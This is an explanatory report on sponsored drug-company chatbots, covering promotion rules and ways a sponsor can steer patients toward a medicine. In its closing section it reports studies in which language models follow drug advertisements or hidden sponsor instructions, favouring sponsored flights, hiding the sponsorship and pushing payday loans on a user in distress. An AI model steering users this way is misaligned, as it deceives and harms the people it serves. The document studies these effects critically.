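# Drug-company chatbots for patients and the rules on promoting medicines

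## What drug-company chatbots are and who pays for them

A drug-company chatbot is a program that answers health questions in conversation and has a sponsor, a maker of medicines that owns, commissions or pays for it. Some of these chatbots cover one drug, others cover one disease, and a few take any health question. They have arrived as patients get used to asking software about their health. TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* cites figures from KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, that put the share of patients who use AI to find medical information at 29% in 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. Those figures cover AI of every kind, and drug-company chatbots probably account for a small part of that use. They differ from other AI tools because their sponsors sell medicines, which the people using the chatbots may soon need.

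### Four kinds of tool

A symptom checker asks about symptoms and suggests possible causes or a next step. Ada Health, a Berlin company, makes one that is free to the public and earns money from business partners, many of them drug companies. Fierce Biotech's *Symptom checking platform developer Ada Health inks partnerships with Sanofi, Takeda, Alnylam* listed those three alongside Pfizer, Novartis and Bayer, and gave the shared aim as awareness of rare and hard-to-diagnose diseases. (BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Ada Health GmbH'* dates the news to June 2021.) Ada's own sales material describes more directly what drug companies get. In a profile for a 2025 industry event, Ada offered to embed its checker in drug-branded websites and patient-support programmes. It also advertises Patient Finder, a product that helps life-sciences companies identify people who have a disease but no diagnosis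 yet. This is useful to drug companies because people usually need a diagnosis before they get a prescription.

General question-and-answer services let users type any question, such as how flu differs from a cold or what the benefits of vitamin C are. Pfizer runs one in the United States, Health Answers by Pfizer, which it says is not a tool to promote its medicines. Companies that sell medicines without making them also run such services. Loblaw, the Canadian retailer that owns the Shoppers Drug Mart pharmacies, launched PC Chat and reported more than 100,000 questions in the first week. A Loblaw executive quoted in Narcity's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* said that marketing was not the main motive, and added that Canadians who feel helped will choose to do more with the company.

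A patient-support chatbot is part of a patient-support programme, a service that a drug company runs for people who already have a prescription for its medicine. These programmes offer reminders, injection training and help with costs. In practice, the boundary is not strict. Novartis and Wefight, a French start-up, developed VIK Sep for people with multiple sclerosis. It answers questions, sends reminders, keeps a diary of medical appointments and offers articles and other patients' accounts of the disease. *Soutenir les patients atteints de sclérose en plaques*, a notice in the French pharmacists' newspaper Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, presents it as help for anyone with the disease, whichever drug they take, and adds that pharmacists might end up recommending it. The Rx Assistant (2026), an American AI "navigation hub" whose customers are drug manufacturers, starts earlier, promising to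 help patients fill their first prescription sooner and to make better use of what the manufacturer spends on supporting them afterwards.

Medical-information chatbots answer questions about how to store a product, what dose to take, or whether it interacts with another drug. Drug companies have long had telephone staff do this job. Doctors and pharmacists ask many of these questions, but patients ask them too. Engineers have published accounts of two such chatbots, which give the best view of how drug-company chatbots work.

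### Scripted and generative bots

A scripted bot picks its replies from a fixed stock of answers. Koman, Fauvelle and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians’ Perceptions of the Use of a Chatbot for Information Seeking*, tested a pilot of such a bot with ten doctors in France. It covered one drug, and its answers came from official documents of the French health authorities, under set topics such as starting, renewing or stopping treatment. When a question was too vague, the bot offered two to four numbered categories and the doctor typed a number. When nothing matched, it asked the doctor to reword the question. The doctors asked it 52 questions and got answers to 24, only seven of them on the first try. One doctor said the answers were clear and quick but not the ones he was looking for.

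A generative bot writes a new answer to each question using a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a reply word by word. Because the model can produce fluent but false statements, developers usually have the software first find relevant passages in chosen documents and give them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The developer also supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. It can set the bot's role, its tone, which sources it should prefer and which subjects it should refuse to discuss.

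*Experiences Developing an AI Chatbot in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, presented by Abedu, Owolabi and colleagues at a workshop in April 2026, describes a bot that combines both designs. The team built it for a global pharmaceutical company under Canadian rules, and two of the paper's writers work at Sandoz, a drug maker. The bot processes a question roughly as follows.

1. The software picks out the drug's name and any mention of a side effect. If the drug comes in several forms, say tablets and injections, it asks which one the user means.
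2. It compares the question with a file of frequently asked questions. If the match is close enough, the stored answer becomes the basis of the reply.
3. If there is no close match, it searches the product monograph (Canada's official document on a drug) and a list of websites that the team's experts have cleared in advance.
4. It passes the passages it found, the question and the earlier conversation to the language model. The prompt tells the model to put the monograph first, to avoid speculation and to keep the answer short.
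5. The user receives the answer with its sources and a score for how far to trust it. The software logs any side effect separately for the company's safety staff.

Someone at the company, or working for it, makes a choice at nearly every step, including how to rank the websites. The team's experts noticed that a search under a drug's generic name brought back details of other manufacturers' versions, which can differ in strength and inactive ingredients. For accuracy, the team ranked the partner company's own pages highest, above those of regulators. That is a fair reason when the question is how to store a particular tablet, but it would be a worse one when the question is which tablet to take.

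### Who pays, and how

In the simplest arrangement, the drug company owns the chatbot. Health Answers by Pfizer is an example, although Pfizer's announcement of it is undated. Koman and colleagues tested a pilot chatbot in June and July 2018. An international drug company, which they do not name, developed it for doctors rather than patients.

A sponsor can also pay an outside developer. On 2 February 2023, Ada Health launched a COVID-19 "care journey" in the United States with what it called Pfizer's "financial and educational support" (Ada Health, 2023). Users filled in a questionnaire that indicated whether they were at high risk of severe illness and might qualify for an antiviral pill. They could then use an independent telehealth firm to consult a clinician, who might prescribe one. Pfizer made one of these pills, Paxlovid. In a disclaimer at the foot of its press release, Ada stated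 that it owned and ran the service independently, that nothing in it was meant to influence the choice of treatment, and that Pfizer had not paid or offered to pay for referrals to its products.

This kind of funding is harder to trace when a developer has many clients. Wefight, which makes VIK Sep, had launched 17 Vik apps, each for one chronic disease or cancer, when Le Quotidien du Médecin published *Wefight combat l'errance thérapeutique*. Silicon Canals lists Wefight's clients as hospitals, drug companies and insurers. One of the apps, Vik Migraine, had more than 21,000 users in May 2021. In *Using a Chatbot to Study Medication Overuse Among Patients Suffering From Headaches*, Bézie, Morisseau and colleagues (2022) name only Wefight as the funder of their research with the app and mention no drug company, so some Vik apps may have no drug-company funding.

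Other sponsors fund a patient organisation, which then offers the tool under its own name. Lai (2021), in *Income-Generating Processes of Free Web-Based Digital Health Tools to Engage Patients*, examined 11 North American patient websites as they stood between September 2013 and August 2014. One, owned by a patient organisation, offered learning modules, acknowledging educational grants from Bayer, Biogen, Novartis, Sanofi Genzyme and Teva. Another had a dictionary of breast-cancer terms partly funded by Bristol-Myers Squibb. Neither tool is a chatbot, and documented, dated cases of a drug company funding a patient group's chatbot are hard to find.

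In the last form, the sponsor buys advertising beside a tool that belongs to someone else. Most of the websites in Lai's sample carried advertisements, usually with a label, but the labels did not always make the sponsor's role clear. One commercial site offered a multiple sclerosis self-assessment that its editorial staff controlled but that was "brought to you by" EMD Serono and Pfizer, which both sold multiple sclerosis drugs. The assessment promised users treatment options, among other things. Another site sold sponsors a full editorial page, with "your content or ours". Its owner also told prospective advertisers that a coupon for a blood-pressure brand had produced more than 28,000 leads, nearly 10% of which turned into prescriptions. Lai did not test this sales claim, but it shows the kind of results advertisers hoped for.

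### Prescription drugs and the rules on promoting them

A prescription drug is a medicine that a patient can get only if a doctor or another authorised professional prescribes it. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can market a new one. The FDA also approves the drug's label, which in this sense is not the sticker on the bottle but many pages of prescribing information that set out the drug's uses, doses and risks. Off-label use means taking or prescribing the drug for a condition, a group of patients or a dose that the label does not cover. Doctors may prescribe off-label and often do, but the company has much less freedom to encourage it.

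The FDA also regulates how companies promote prescription drugs, through its Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP). *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion* (Kalola and Dean, 2019), written by two OPDP staff members, explains how this works. Promotion must be truthful, balanced and not misleading. The office does not approve material in advance, though a company may ask for its opinion. For most products, companies submit material when it first appears in public, so reviewers see it at about the same time as everyone else. If reviewers find a violation, they can write to the company and ask it to stop. They also take complaints from health professionals, and have a better chance of stopping misleading promotion if the complaint includes evidence, such as a copy of the material.

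Reviewing promotional material works best when there is a fixed copy to check. A brochure, a television advertisement or a slide deck is the same for every reader, so a company lawyer can approve it once. A scripted bot is similar, because the company can print and submit every answer it is able to give. A generative bot writes each answer in response to a patient's question, and another patient who words the same question differently may get a different answer. The company could submit the system prompt, the source documents and a sample of conversations, which would tell a reviewer a good deal, but the reviewer still couldn't check the bot's future answers in advance. Sales representatives have always talked about drugs without a script, and OPDP staff go to medical conferences partly to watch companies' exhibits. But a representative talks mostly to doctors, one at a time, while a chatbot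 can hold thousands of conversations at once with people who have no medical training.

Whether a chatbot may advertise a prescription drug to patients depends partly on the country. The United States allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public, within the rules just described. New Zealand also allows it. European Union law bans it, though companies there may promote prescription-only medicines to doctors and pharmacists. The same chatbot message can therefore be legal in the United States and illegal in France. Lai points out that online material easily crosses these borders. Some companies limit where their tools are available. Pfizer offers Health Answers only in the United States, and Ada warned that people outside certain American states might not be able to open its page of COVID-19 treatment options.

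### An invented example: the Drug A chatbot

The following case is invented, and so are the drug, its maker and its users. Drug A is a prescription medicine for migraine. Regulators have approved it to treat migraine attacks in adults once they begin, and not to prevent them. It can raise blood pressure. Cheap generic medicines do the same job. Its maker pays for a migraine chatbot that is open to the public, and the chatbot is generative, so nobody at the company has written or read its answers in advance. Four users write to it:

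1. "I get pain behind one eye. What is it?"
2. "What can I take?"
3. "Can I take Drug A daily to prevent attacks?"
4. "I have felt dizzy since I started Drug A."

The user with eye pain has no diagnosis and mentions no medicine. Migraine is one of several possible causes, and a few others, such as acute glaucoma, need urgent care. The user who asks what to take has not named a drug either, so the chatbot may mention Drug A, the generics, both or neither.

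Daily use to prevent attacks would be off-label. It may also be a bad idea, because frequent use of medicines for acute headache can bring on more headaches, a disorder called medication-overuse headache. Under the usual definition, given by Bézie and colleagues, a person with this disorder already had a headache disorder, has headaches on more than 15 days a month, and has taken such medicines for over three months on at least 10 or 15 days a month, depending on the medicine.

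The user who feels dizzy has not asked a question. The dizziness may come from Drug A, perhaps through its effect on blood pressure, or it may have another cause. This is the only one of the four messages that could be a report of a side effect.

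## How a chatbot can steer a patient toward one medicine

A company that pays for a migraine chatbot presumably hopes to sell more of its migraine drug. That hope is a problem for users only if it changes what the chatbot tells them. Steering means shifting a user toward the sponsor's medicine for a reason other than the user's interest, even if the answer is medically acceptable.

### What counts as steering

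One way to apply the definition is to imagine that a rival company or a public hospital had paid for the software, while the user, the question and the medical evidence stayed the same. If the chatbot would then favour Drug A less, the difference comes from the sponsorship, which has nothing to do with the patient. Steering can also be unintentional. A developer might fill the chatbot with the sponsor's documents because they were the easiest to get, and this is still steering if it makes the answers lean toward Drug A.

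An error is a false or unsafe statement, regardless of who benefits. *Questions about Pfizer's GenAI 'Health Answers'* (2025), an item in the health-news outlet STAT's technology newsletter, describes a reporter asking Health Answers by Pfizer whether a person can die from touching fentanyl. The Pfizer chatbot replied that touching the drug was potentially life-threatening, while ChatGPT told him that this is a common misconception. Nothing suggests that the mistake was related to Pfizer's sales. Error and steering can overlap, though. If a drug company's chatbot were unreliable but unbiased, it should make mistakes in all directions, so chance would be a weak explanation if its mistakes nearly always favored the company's own medicine.

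A chatbot can honestly recommend its sponsor's drug. Suppose a user writes that the generics have failed her, that her blood pressure is normal and that she wants something for attacks once they begin. Drug A, the sponsor's product, may well be worth raising with her doctor, and a hospital-funded chatbot might suggest it too. The recommendation is honest, even though the sponsor profits, because it doesn't depend on who paid for the chatbot.

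Labelled advertising resembles steering because it also pushes people toward a medicine for the seller's benefit, but the user can see that it is advertising. She can discount a box beside the chat marked "advertisement", whereas steering happens inside answers that the chatbot presents as its own help. Naming the sponsor at the bottom of the screen doesn't make those answers labelled advertising, because the user still can't tell which sentences the sponsor's money affected.

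A chatbot can steer patients even when everything it says is true. Suppose that whenever someone asks "What can I take?", it accurately describes four good options and lists Drug A, its sponsor's product, first. A doctor who read one of these answers would probably find no fault with it. Whether it is steering depends on why Drug A comes first. If the list is alphabetical, Drug A would come first under any sponsor, so the chatbot isn't steering. It is steering if the developer told it to open with the sponsor's product, or if Drug A comes first because the software drew mostly on the sponsor's documents. The harm to one patient may be small, such as paying more for the same relief, and there may be none if she reads the whole list and then follows her doctor's advice. Across thousands of conversations, a small effect could still be worth a lot to the sponsor.

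How strict to be about chatbots that steer patients toward one medicine depends on how far users believe they are using something like a clinic. Someone who describes her symptoms to a health chatbot may believe this, while supermarket shoppers know they are in a shop, and few of them think it sinister that the store puts its own brands at eye level. How many chatbot users hold this belief, and how strongly, will vary with how the company presents the tool.

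### Routes from the sponsor to the patient

**The threshold for suggesting the disease.** A careful chatbot would give the user with pain behind one eye several possible causes, ask about redness and blurred vision, and list the signs that need urgent care. A chatbot with a low threshold would say "this could be migraine" after a question or two. That statement is true of many people with headaches. If the chatbot makes it to nearly all of them, more people will think they have migraine, and some will want a drug for it. In the same newsletter, STAT quotes Ken Mandl of Boston Children's Hospital, who coined the word "biomarkup" for the way commercial interests can shape seemingly objective measures such as laboratory tests. He argues that many algorithms work like such tests, because they drive a diagnosis and therefore a treatment. Lowering the threshold is wasteful for the maker of Drug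 A, because some of the new patients will end up on the cheap generics. It is much better suited to a company that dominates its market.

A chatbot can steer a patient through what its answer names, leaves out or puts first. It can call Drug A by its name and lump the generics together as "older medicines". It can give Drug A three sentences and everything else one. Omissions can also make people who already take the drug more likely to stay on it. The chatbot might tell the user who has felt dizzy since starting Drug A that new medicines often take some getting used to, without suggesting that she have her blood pressure checked.

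**Which documents the software retrieves.** If a chatbot searches a collection of documents before it answers, its answers depend on which documents someone included and how they ranked them. If the Drug A bot ranked its sponsor's pages first, as Abedu and colleagues' Canadian bot did, the question "What can I take?" might bring up five passages about Drug A and one about generics. The language model would summarise all six accurately. Checking the answer against its sources would not reveal the bias, because the bias lies in the choice of sources.

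A company can steer patients through hidden instructions in the chatbot's system prompt. A crude instruction would be to mention Drug A whenever a user asks about treatment. A subtler one, such as "Do not discuss prices", would not name Drug A. It would remove the generics' main advantage from every conversation, yet it sounds prudent in a country where the price depends on the patient's insurance. Other instructions protect users, such as one against suggesting that they take Drug A daily. Experiments can measure how strongly commercial instructions sway a model, and researchers at Mount Sinai have run a similar one with advertisements.

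**The "next step" link.** A neutral answer may end with a button, "Talk to a clinician today", that opens a page about Drug A. Companies did something similar with search engines. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, described sponsored search results with addresses that suggested help with understanding high blood pressure but led straight to the promotional site for one blood-pressure drug, such as Bystolic. A link to a prescriber can influence treatment more than a link to a brochure. Pfizer chose a company called Populus to arrange prescribing for its migraine drug Nurtec. In a letter to Pfizer published by Senator Durbin's office, senators cited a Populus co-founder's claim that more than 90% of eligible patients get the brand whose marketing they clicked on. Populus sells this service and so has a reason to boast, and the figure excludes patients it counts as ineligible.

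**The health profile.** A chatbot can also collect information that the company later uses for marketing. Suppose the user with eye pain opens an account and enters her age, blood pressure and history of headaches because the chatbot offers better answers if she does. The next week she gets an email about Drug A. If the email is plainly an advertisement, it is debatable whether this counts as steering. But she gave the information to get help, and the company used it to target her as a customer.

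### What an outsider could detect

These routes leave very different traces.

| Route | In a single answer | Across many conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold for migraine | Rarely: "it could be migraine" is usually defensible | Yes: the chatbot suggests migraine even when the symptoms point elsewhere |
| Naming, omission and order | An expert may notice an omission; the order alone proves little | Yes: Drug A comes first more often than a neutral rule would put it |
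| Choice of documents | Partly: cited sources are visible, missing ones are not | Yes: the same few sources keep coming back |
| Hidden instructions | Seldom | Sometimes: a stock phrase recurs, or a subject never comes up |
| "Next step" link | Yes, though any fee behind it may be invisible | Yes: users with different needs get the same destination |
| Health profile used for marketing | No | No: it shows in later messages and in the company's records |

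The number of conversations a tester needs depends on how strongly the chatbot favours one drug. If four options are equally good and a neutral chatbot lists them in random order, Drug A should come first in 25% of answers. If a tester asks ten times and Drug A comes first every time, the probability of that happening by chance is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A cautious sponsor could choose a smaller bias, which would be harder to detect. A tester needs roughly 70 answers to tell a rate of 40% from one of 25%, and about 600 to tell 30% from 25%. (Both figures allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference.) The tester also needs a comparison, ideally the same questions put to a similar chatbot that has no sponsor, since language models may favour a famous brand simply because people have written more about it, whoever paid for the chatbot.

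Someone inside the company could learn much of this in an afternoon by reading the system prompt and the list of documents. They might miss something, because a model doesn't always follow its instructions, but they would know what the company had asked it to do. The older cases of sponsored health software depended on the same kind of internal record.

### Three precedents

In early 2010, a television advertisement invited Americans to take a depression test on WebMD, a popular health website. Eli Lilly, which made the antidepressant Cymbalta, funded the test, which had ten yes-or-no questions. According to CBS News' *WebMD's Depression Test Has Only One (Sponsored) Answer*, a person who answered "no" to all ten, including the one about thoughts of death, was placed in the "lower risk" group but still saw the message "You may be at risk for major depression." A note on the page named Lilly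 as the funder, and an advertisement for Cymbalta ran beside the test.

Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, wrote to WebMD's chief executive that February. He asked for every contract and communication about creating the test, including any between WebMD and Lilly, according to Policy and Medicine's *Letters from Grassley* (2010). He also asked for a chart of the money WebMD had received from drug companies, device makers and insurers since January 2008, with the reason for each payment. These records could have shown who chose the questions. WebMD said publicly that its controls assured its editorial integrity. It also replied to Grassley, whose press secretary confirmed the reply but would not comment on it, according to MM+M's *Senator probes WebMD on depression test* (2010).

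Daniel Carlat made the more serious accusation in a blog post quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *WebMD, Eli Lilly and a quiz about depression*. He pointed out that nine of the ten questions came from the standard criteria for depression, while the tenth asked about physical pain. Lilly was promoting Cymbalta for people with both depression and pain. Carlat concluded that Lilly's marketing staff had picked the pain question, though a note on the page said WebMD's editors selected and controlled the content. The match with Lilly's marketing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who wrote the question. There is much stronger evidence that no set of answers produced a clean result. WebMD changed the test after Grassley's letter and the public criticism.

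A second quiz asked older men whether they were "sad and/or grumpy" and whether they fell asleep after dinner. Abbott Laboratories, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, ran it on a website about low testosterone, or "low T". Public Citizen reported that the site then invited men to learn about treatment on AndroGel's promotional site. AbbVie, a company that Abbott spun off, later took over the quiz. In The Legal Examiner's *"Is It Low T" Quiz Was Written on Toilet Paper*, a law-firm blogger found no mention of AndroGel on the AbbVie version, only small print about AbbVie's support. The site may have changed between Public Citizen's visit and the blogger's. The evidence that the quiz led directly to the brand therefore comes mainly from Public Citizen's account of the Abbott version, though the Arizona Daily Star also described the quiz as part of a web page for AndroGel.

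The website's questions came from an older test that doctors call the ADAM questionnaire. According to Science-Based Medicine, a Dr Morley devised it at the request of Organon, a Dutch drug company. Under the scoring rule given in *Testosterone Therapy for Late-Onset Hypogonadism*, a man probably has low testosterone if he answers "yes" to the first or seventh of its ten questions, or to more than three of them. The test identifies 88% of men who have the deficiency but correctly clears only 60% of those who don't. If 100 men in a group of 1,000 had low testosterone, a proportion chosen only to keep the sums easy, the questionnaire would flag 88 of them and 360 of the other 900. Only about one flagged man in five would have the condition.

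A quiz like this sends a lot of healthy men to ask about testosterone. That needn't matter if doctors then order blood tests and rely on the results. The American urologists' guideline, as summarised in *The Optimal Indication for Testosterone Replacement Therapy in Late Onset Hypogonadism*, requires two low early-morning testosterone measurements as well as symptoms, and advises against using questionnaires to decide who is a candidate for treatment. However, *Social Media Promotion of Health Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis or Overuse* attributes part of the rise in testosterone testing and prescribing since 2000 to "low T" awareness campaigns, though it does not single out this quiz.

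Stephen Benn, one of the men who sued after taking AndroGel, alleged that the drug causes heart attacks and strokes and that its makers had run an aggressive "disease awareness" campaign without naming the product. According to Courthouse News, he also alleged that the quiz's author wrote it on toilet paper and thought it "crappy". In an order in another of the cases, *Mitchell et al v. AbbVie, Inc. et al*, a federal court noted evidence that AndroGel's marketing may have influenced some patients and their doctors. The court treated the claim of a wider campaign to create an off-label market as the plaintiffs' contention. Neither the complaint nor the order separates the quiz's effect from that of the other marketing.

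The third case is the best proven, although it targeted doctors. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied patient-record software that showed doctors alerts about the patient in front of them. In January 2020, the United States Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid maker in return for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of the maker's drugs. According to the department, drug companies that paid for alerts could help choose the guidelines behind them, set the conditions under which they appeared and sometimes draft the wording. The equivalents on the Drug A bot would be the documents, the threshold and the system prompt. The civil settlement also covered deals over thirteen other alerts, but the department's claims about those remained allegations.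 A doctor looking at one of the alerts could not have known that a drug company had helped design it, whereas prosecutors could demand the company's records.

### Health Answers by Pfizer

Health Answers by Pfizer is the most useful current example of a chatbot open to the public. Pfizer launched it in February 2025, later added a Spanish version, and was still running it in August 2026. Pfizer sells the migraine drug Nurtec, so a person who asks Health Answers what to take for migraine is in much the same position as a user of the Drug A bot.

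Pfizer has published several safeguards for its chatbot. Pfizer's *How it Works* lists Harvard Health Publishing, Healthline and First Databank among the sources, along with medical journals and government agencies. Pfizer says it chose them partly for their independence from commercial influence. Software then checks that each answer is faithful to its source. If the approved sources don't contain enough information, the chatbot draws an answer from the open internet and marks it "unverified". According to Pfizer's *Terms and Conditions*, OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini writes these answers, using information from before October 2023. They could therefore miss a medicine approved since then, whether Pfizer or another company makes it.

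Independent clinicians also review a random sample of answers to see whether they agree with current guidelines. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it is less good at finding steering. A list of acceptable migraine drugs with Nurtec always at the top would pass every time, unless the reviewers also counted how often it came first. An outside board advises Pfizer on its AI policies. Users can fill in a health profile to get personal answers, but Pfizer does not personalise answers about medicines. This rules out one possible way of steering patients, which is to tailor drug suggestions to their personal information.

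Pfizer's broadest promise about Health Answers, made in *Our Promise*, is that the service operates independently from other parts of the company. On the home page, Pfizer adds that its drug business does not influence the service. STAT reported that Health Answers links to services for finding a doctor, such as Zocdoc and BetterHelp, and to the telehealth service on PfizerForAll, Pfizer's own patient portal, which links back to Health Answers. The telehealth clinicians can prescribe Pfizer's drugs or another treatment. Pfizer warns Health Answers users that it may earn a fee when they click on a link or book an appointment. According to the terms, software selects the affiliate products by keyword, and Pfizer takes no responsibility for evaluating them.

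Pfizer can benefit in two ways when its chatbot links a user to another service. An outside partner pays a referral fee, which gives Pfizer a reason to refer people but not to steer them toward a Pfizer drug. A link to PfizerForAll may lead to a prescription for one. In a letter to the telehealth firm involved, published by Senator Durbin's office (2025), senators wrote that the portal "appears intended to steer patients toward particular medications" and raised the federal Anti-Kickback Statute. Pfizer says it does not pay the clinicians to prescribe its products. None of this contradicts the claim that the chatbot's answers are independent, but that claim doesn't cover the links. A user who reads a neutral answer and then clicks the PfizerForAll link arrives at a Pfizer service.

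Pfizer can use data from Health Answers for marketing, although its home page describes the service as free, with "no catches". STAT found that the site prompts users to create an optional profile. They can then agree to receive personalised marketing from "Pfizer Affiliate Partners", based on how they use the site and the health information they have entered. In *Protecting your privacy* (2025), Pfizer reserves the right to use personal data to tailor its marketing campaigns and recommend its partners' products. It needs the user's permission to promote products elsewhere, and it says it does not sell the data, as state laws define selling. Pfizer's *Health Data Policy* (2025), which covers residents of Connecticut, Nevada and Washington, also lists measuring how well promotional campaigns work as a possible use. Once Pfizer has removed identifying details, the policy allows it to use the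 data for any lawful purpose, including commercial ones, with no exception for the drug business.

On the home page, Pfizer also invites people to ask about their symptoms but says Health Answers is not a symptom checker, although one of its campaign pages has "symptom-checker" in the web address. Once users describe symptoms, it matters how readily the chatbot suggests a disease. When STAT's reporter asked about a sore knee, the chatbot listed a range of plausible causes and advised seeing a doctor, which is a reasonable answer.

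No published evidence shows that Health Answers favours Pfizer's medicines, but nobody outside the company appears to have published a systematic test. The independent clinicians who audit answers for Pfizer would be well placed to run one, but the company has described only how its engineers review the audit results. The chatbot's terms of use make an outside test difficult. They forbid users to collect answers automatically, try to trick the chatbot or publish what it writes. They also prohibit mining the content manually, so typing in 600 migraine questions by hand might break them too. STAT's reporter did publish some answers, and Pfizer updated the product after he told the company about the one on fentanyl.

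## Whether commercial influence changes AI answers and prescriptions

Sponsoring a chatbot can increase a medicine's sales only if the commercial material changes the chatbot's answers, the answers change what patients ask their doctors for, and those requests change what the doctors prescribe. No published study appears to have tested a real drug company's chatbot for any of these effects. Researchers have instead shown drug advertisements to general-purpose AI models, put hidden sponsorship deals in the instructions of travel assistants, and sent actors to see doctors. There is good evidence that commercial material changes answers and that requests change prescriptions, but very little on whether a chatbot's answer makes a patient ask for a particular drug.

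### From commercial material to the answer

The most relevant study is *Ad-verse Effects*, which Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026. It comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. Shryock (2026) describes the design in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. Doctors wrote 33 clinical cases, and the team gave them to 12 AI models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team presented the cases either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the possible treatments stayed the same. The team ran four experiments of this kind and collected 258,559 responses.

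HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that models required to recommend one of four named drugs chose the advertised one 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. The advertisement therefore shifted about one in five of the answers that would otherwise have gone to another drug. In four of at most 396 pairings of a model with a case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

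In an earlier public version of the study, Google's models shifted most, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's barely moved, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*. Inc. Russia gives the average shifts as 29.8, 10.9 and about 2 percentage points. These results apply to the models and conditions tested, and later versions could behave differently. But they suggest that language models don't have to be so easily swayed by promotional text, and that a developer's choice of model affects how much such text will influence a health chatbot.

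The advertisements mostly shifted the models' recommendations among acceptable treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or for a drug that was plainly a worse choice. That is some comfort to patients, but it also makes the influence hard to notice, as Omar pointed out. The invented Drug A does the same job as the cheap generics, so it is the sort of drug that advertising could lead models to recommend more often.

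General tests of a chatbot's quality are unlikely to detect commercial influence on its answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that a version of ChatGPT built to include personalised advertisements in its replies scored only about 2% lower on standard benchmarks.

In a subset of free-text answers in the Mount Sinai study, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time. Answers that favoured the advertised drug contained 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for the other answers. Some of that gap would exist without advertising, because a model that recommends a drug has to give reasons, and a few of those reasons will be true statements that the advertisement also makes. Even so, a patient reading such an answer would get much of the company's sales pitch, usually with no sign of where it came from.

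The very large number of responses makes the average precise for these 33 cases, but it doesn't show how well the cases represent the questions patients ask. The team also included the advertisement in the model's input. The experiment gives no reason to think that the answers would change if a company showed advertisements beside the chat without including them in that input.

An advertisement placed before a case differs from a sponsor's hidden instruction because it contains claims about a drug but no directions for the model. It may work because it gives the model more material about one drug than about the other three. An instruction in the system prompt works because the model follows it, and it needn't contain any facts about the medicine. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority over what the user types. The user might also see the advertisement, but not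 the system prompt. The Mount Sinai results are therefore better evidence about a chatbot that retrieves its sponsor's documents, which also puts promotional text in front of the model, than about one instructed to favour the sponsor's product.

In a 2026 study of how language models handle conflicts of interest, Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as booking assistants for a flight website. They told each model, in a system prompt hidden from the user, that the site had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and had two options on similar schedules, a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

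Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model went through each experiment 100 times. On average, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All twelve are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the newest models might do better or worse. Older models do stay in use, though: Pfizer's terms for Health Answers still name GPT-4o. (Nothing suggests that Pfizer gives it any instruction of this kind.)

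In another version, the user asked to book the cheaper airline by name. The open-weight models still brought up a sponsored flight 42% of the time. When they did, they described it more favourably than the requested flight in about half of cases and did not make the sponsorship clear in 72%. A patient who asks a drug company's chatbot about a generic is in a similar position.

Maier and colleagues then tested four additions that ordinary users could make to their messages to counter this. The most effective was a sentence of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) that asked the assistant to start with a neutral comparison table. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for OpenAI's, which shows that the models could already compare the flights fairly.

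Asking for a comparison table would probably help less with choosing a migraine drug than with choosing a flight. The cheaper flight is the obvious choice once the two fares are listed together, but a table of four suitable medicines has no obvious best choice. If the sponsor's instructions or documents left out prices or rival drugs, the table would also lack some of the most useful information. Patients would also have to know to ask for one.

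The most worrying result came from a further experiment, in which the system prompt told a general assistant to promote three payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The user then described being in financial distress. The ten open-weight models promoted a payday lender or loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues scored the answers by searching for key words, so a warning against such loans could have counted as promotion. They read 30 replies by hand and estimated this error rate at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate several times higher. Even at that higher rate, the models would have promoted payday lending in most trials.

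Maier and colleagues do not propose the comparison table as a remedy for the payday loans. A table helps people who have a good option and need to see it, but this user was hearing about lenders she would do better to avoid altogether. The researchers conclude that the only remaining protection is the developer's safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

These results may not carry over to medicines. The instruction to "promote" the lenders was blunter than the mention of sponsoring airlines, and nobody has tried it with a dangerous drug, a subject on which developers train their models to be cautious. When the sponsors were study tools and the user brought a maths problem that the model could solve itself, GPT-4o promoted them only 4% of the time. Models may go along with a sponsor when its product seems to fit what the user needs. If so, the lender result is probably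 a better guide than the maths result to how a migraine chatbot would answer a person in pain who asks what to take, because a sponsor's drug would seem to fit that need.

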